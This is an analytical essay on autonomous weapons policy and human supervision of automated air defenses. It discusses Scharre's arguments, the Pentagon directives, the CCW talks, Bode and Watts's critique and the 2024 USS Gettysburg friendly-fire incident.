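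Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive also does not determine how much damage it can do. A Harpy, an offensive weapon, can make one wrong attack, while an air defense battery that goes wrong can make several before its crew stops it. "Defensive" is shorthand for the four limits plus an urgent need. It works for a Phalanx gun on a crewed ship, but it could mislead anyone who applied it to a new weapon without checking each limit.

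One objection to this is that Scharre's exceptions will widen. If an uncrewed vehicle may shoot back, a commander can go on the offensive by sending it somewhere it is bound to be attacked. Two such vehicles from opposing sides might each treat the other as the attacker. An uncrewed vehicle also has less need to defend itself than a crewed ship, because nobody dies if the vehicle is lost.

The best reply to the objection is that each new exception has to pass the same test as the first. A rule could keep a vehicle's damage potential low by letting it fire only at whatever is attacking it, with limited force and without giving chase. A military could accept that rule and still refuse to let the vehicle look for targets. This answers the objection in principle, but whether militaries will stop there depends on the rules they write and keep.

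### What the Pentagon's rules allow

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, which Scharre helped draft, contained most of his limits four years before his paper. It required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons were exempt if they defended crewed bases or platforms against saturation attacks, or against attacks that left very little time to respond. These exempt weapons could not select people as targets.

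The Department of Defense replaced that text in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps the exception for crewed bases and platforms. It also lets supervised weapons skip the review when they defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous, as long as the weapons fire only at equipment.

The exception has therefore widened, largely in line with the objection. The new category covers vehicles with no crew on board, and so no operator who could disable the weapon by hand. It still requires supervision, so Scharre's fail-dangerous vehicle, which fires in self-defense after losing contact, does not qualify and would need the senior review. An offensive autonomous weapon would also need that review, but neither version of the directive bans it.

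Supporters and critics of the 2023 directive agree that it changed little overall. In the Defense Department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core "remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The 2023 version was still in force in August 2026, with no amendment shown in the official list of directives, *DoW Directives*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). In July, Tan (2026) called for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* because people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

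### The Geneva talks and Scharre's own proposals

A directive binds only one country's military. The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules, with a draft due in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer then proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

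The conference ended on November 21 with less than that. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could also view it negatively. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference did not produce a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

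Scharre has long wanted international limits, though not necessarily a general ban. In 2016 he called for "common norms, or 'rules of the road,'" to keep autonomous weapons from setting off a crisis. He pointed out that rival states had regulated other weapons they considered destabilizing, such as anti-ballistic missiles.

In *Army of None*, Scharre considers four possibilities: a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, rules for how autonomous weapons behave, and a general principle about human judgment in war. He doubts a complete ban would succeed. Countries would be giving up something that might be very useful, and they would have trouble checking whether their rivals had done the same, since the only difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be software.

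He sees better prospects for a ban on anti-personnel weapons, because militaries would lose less by agreeing to it. Such a ban would not cover Aegis, Patriot and similar defenses, so negotiators would not have to write an exception for them. It also would not cover drones that hunt radars during a crisis. Rules of the road might address such drones, if countries could agree on when an uncrewed vehicle may fire in self-defense.

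## Can a human supervisor stop a fast weapon in time?

Scharre recognizes that a supervisor may not always be able to step in. In his 2016 paper, he compares supervised weapons to a self-driving car with a brake and a steering wheel. If the car is moving slowly and the passenger is attentive, the controls make it safer. At highway speed in dense traffic, especially with an inattentive passenger, he calls them "merely the illusion of control." He thinks the people who oversee high-speed trading programs are in much the same position.

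Scharre argues that a supervisor can still keep one mistake from becoming many. How much this helps depends on how quickly the mistakes follow one another. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 were ten days apart, which gave the Army time to change its procedures. If a battery had misidentified a formation of eight friendly aircraft as missiles, it might have fired at all of them before anyone understood what was happening. Automatic fire is most justified during saturation attacks, but the weapons also fire fastest then, so a supervisor has the least power to limit mistakes.

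The supervisor also has to realize that something is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Scharre uses the accident to show that people can't correct a system they don't understand. Stopping a weapon ought to be easier than repairing a reactor, because a crew can cease fire without knowing what caused the fault. But during a real attack, ceasing fire may get the crew killed, so a supervisor who only suspects a mistake has a good reason to let the weapon keep firing.

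### Bode and Watts's objection

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that human control over air defenses has already become meaningless in some targeting decisions. Even opponents of autonomous weapons have tended to accept these defenses. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defense remained under meaningful human control. It gave reasons similar to Scharre's, namely that these systems work in fairly controlled settings, shoot at munitions and let a person override them.

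Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defense systems that at least sixty countries have used. Eleven are short-range systems, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each one, they gathered public information from manufacturers, defense ministries, think tanks and the press, and traced how upgrades had changed the operator's job. They also looked for figures on how quickly each system can fire in automatic mode after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once.

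Several of the short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Within that time, a supervisor has to notice the target, decide whether the computer has identified it correctly and, if necessary, stop the shot. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in six seconds.

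Bode and Watts examined several disasters, including Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020. They concluded that automation had left operators with a role that was "minimal" but "impossibly complex". An operator who mostly watches has too little to do for long periods, then suddenly has too much. The operator also gets less practice at the decisions the computer now makes, so the computer's bad decisions become harder to spot. This agrees with Hawley's research on Patriot crews, on which Bode and Watts rely heavily.

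Governments have bought and upgraded these systems for decades without openly discussing what the operators can really do. Bode and Watts's larger claim is that this has made a very small human role seem normal and appropriate. They think it could also weaken any treaty that requires "meaningful human control", because the requirement would exclude very little if a person with a six-second veto counted as being in control.

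One proposal is that international law should set three conditions for control over specific targeting decisions. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output, for example by checking it against other sources. Under this proposal, operators should also be able to abort an attack.

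### What Scharre could say in reply

Scharre could accept nearly everything Bode and Watts say about the six seconds, because in his account people exercise judgment earlier, when they decide what the weapon may attack and when to switch it to automatic. An Aegis captain who approves rules for engaging cruise missiles months before a deployment has plenty of time to think about them, though not about any particular missile.

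The catalogue also describes what weapons can do, which may differ from what crews let them do, as Bode and Watts acknowledge. Rules of engagement are mostly secret and change often, and a military may have an automatic mode that it seldom uses. Their case studies are of famous disasters, which can show how human control fails but not how often. In one of them, Iran Air 655, the captain ordered the shot, so it wasn't a failure of supervised fire.

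But judgments made in advance can be wrong too. Bode and Watts cite a British inquiry's finding that Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered the many types found worldwide, not just the known threat in Iraq. Such broad criteria made it easier to mistake a Tornado for a missile. The crew that night had not written the criteria and could do little about them in the minute it had.

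The argument about norms is harder to assess, because a study of air defenses alone can't rule out that governments may have accepted a narrow exception for missile defense without lowering their standards for other weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive gives Bode and Watts some support, since it extended the exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

Their three conditions would improve supervision even if one rejects their conclusion. An upgrade to the French Crotale, for example, gave operators an infrared camera. Its manufacturer says that radar shows only that something is there, while the camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. This gives them some basis for disagreeing with the computer. But strictly enforcing the conditions might prevent a navy from using automatic fire against the attacks that most require it.

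### The chess analogy

Scharre thinks we usually don't have to choose between people and machines, and his main example is chess. World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he launched "advanced chess", also called centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. The computer catches blunders, while the person manages strategy and directs the computer toward promising lines of play. In 2016 Scharre wrote that such teams played better than people or computers alone, and he proposed "centaur warfighting" on the same model.

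A footnote in the same paper limits the analogy. Scharre writes that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer's play and may introduce errors. He compares this to supervised weapons during a saturation attack. He also expected this time limit to rise as computers improved, until people added nothing no matter how long they had.

Human players now add little to the best chess programs, so chess is no longer good evidence that teams of people and machines beat machines alone. The programs are far stronger than any human, and a grandmaster who overruled one in a timed game would usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, players can take days over a move and consult programs, but most top-level games end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to make a difference.

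A human supervisor can still be useful. Unlike a chess program, which always has the position of every piece and a definition of winning, an air defense computer may misidentify what it detects, and a person may know something that isn't in its data. Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than a handful of missiles, information the satellites could not provide. He also had minutes rather than seconds to think.

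Whether a person should be able to overrule the machine also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a supervisor stops nine out of ten wrong shots but also one out of every hundred correct ones. If the machine would take 1,000 correct shots at missiles and one wrong shot at a friendly aircraft, the supervisor would on average save 0.9 aircraft and let ten missiles through. In 2003, Patriot took nine shots at Iraqi missiles and two at friendly aircraft. With that record, the same supervisor would on average save 1.8 aircraft and let 0.09 missiles through.

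These error rates are invented, and real crews would probably do worse when rushed. Still, the example shows why one rule for human control won't suit every situation. A veto is most useful when there are many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles, but it can be harmful in a heavy attack, when nearly everything on the screen is a missile. The chess analogy doesn't account for this because chess has no equivalent of hitting a friendly aircraft by mistake.

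### The Gettysburg shootdown

The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg faced a real test of human supervision in the early hours of December 22, 2024. The ship was in charge of air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected.

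Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the incident, based on the Navy's 152-page investigation. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s were still returning to the carrier, and the ship had marked them as "unknown". Within about a minute it fired a missile at each. The first crew saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. All four crew members survived. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

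The captain decided to shoot. The Navy released only a heavily redacted report, and press accounts of it don't say which of Aegis's control settings was in use. The shootdown is therefore better evidence of how a person can make a bad decision with information from an automated system, and it can't be counted as a failure of automatic fire.

That information was poor. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had been failing intermittently, and so had Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

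The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames too little training together and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. Investigators found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They still put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent."

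Scharre's argument depends on what happened after the first shot. People outside the ship soon had evidence of the mistake. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had taken for a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

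It isn't clear why the ship fired only twice. The Washington Times (2025) says that the second missile "deactivated before impact", which might suggest that someone aborted it. Air Force Times and The War Zone say only that it missed, and that its motor burned out before it reached the aircraft. Neither explains why the crew spared the third F/A-18. Someone on the Gettysburg may have recognized the mistake in time, but the evidence doesn't show that a supervisor limited the damage. A weapon that kept firing once a minute would have fired about five times before an order came.

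Months before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had offered an unofficial explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that Aegis automatically sends a coded challenge before a missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that replies correctly. He believed that software faults on the Gettysburg had delayed some of those replies, along with other messages that would have identified the jet. He also wrote that someone on the carrier announced over the air defense radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

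A Navy official later confirmed to reporters that the software fault affecting friend-or-foe identification extended beyond one ship, calling it "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. Scharre warns that identical weapons can share a fault in this way. Other crews apparently avoided the same mistake, which gives some support to his view that people are less uniform than software.

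The case supports Bode and Watts more directly, because all three of their conditions were missing: the crew did not know about an important weakness in its equipment, the captain had lost track of the situation, and nobody effectively questioned the conclusion that the jets were hostile. A person still made the decision, so simply requiring human approval would not have prevented the shootdown.

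Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighter jets lost in apparent friendly-fire incidents. The latest was an F-16 that another U.S. aircraft shot down on December 4, 2026, through "incorrect targeting", according to Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*. That loss shows misidentification remains a problem, but it isn't evidence about ship or ground defenses. Friendly-fire losses can test Scharre's case only where investigators establish what kind of control the shooter was using.

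### Approving shots at massed drones

Drones complicate the argument from speed because many are slow. A drone flying at 185 kilometers per hour, the Harpy's top speed, needs about 195 seconds to cover ten kilometers. An operator who takes five seconds to approve each shot could approve 38 in that time. A missile flying at 1,200 kilometers per hour covers the same distance in 30 seconds, which leaves time for only six approvals.

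This calculation leaves out the time the weapon needs to aim and fire, but it shows that a person could approve every shot against a small group of drones. One operator would run out of time if a hundred arrived together. The defenders could add operators, switch to automatic fire or let one person approve a whole group of targets at once.

Group approval would keep a person in the loop by Scharre and Horowitz's definition, because someone has chosen the particular group. But the approval could be nearly meaningless. If the computer had wrongly placed a friendly aircraft among forty drones, the operator could easily miss it and authorize an attack on it with a single press of the button. A supervisor watching an automatic weapon fire at one target after another might have a better chance of saving that aircraft, if it was near the end of the list.

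Scharre wrote in 2016 that an enemy's autonomous weapons could speed up fighting and so create more situations in which militaries would want supervised fire. He thought people could still supervise as long as communications held. In late 2025 he still considered automatic defense a narrow exception. But if drone attacks become routine, defenders may formally keep to his limits, with a crew on site and only objects as targets, while leaving automatic fire on for much longer than he had in mind. The supervisor would then have to stay alert for hours, which Hawley's research suggests people do badly.
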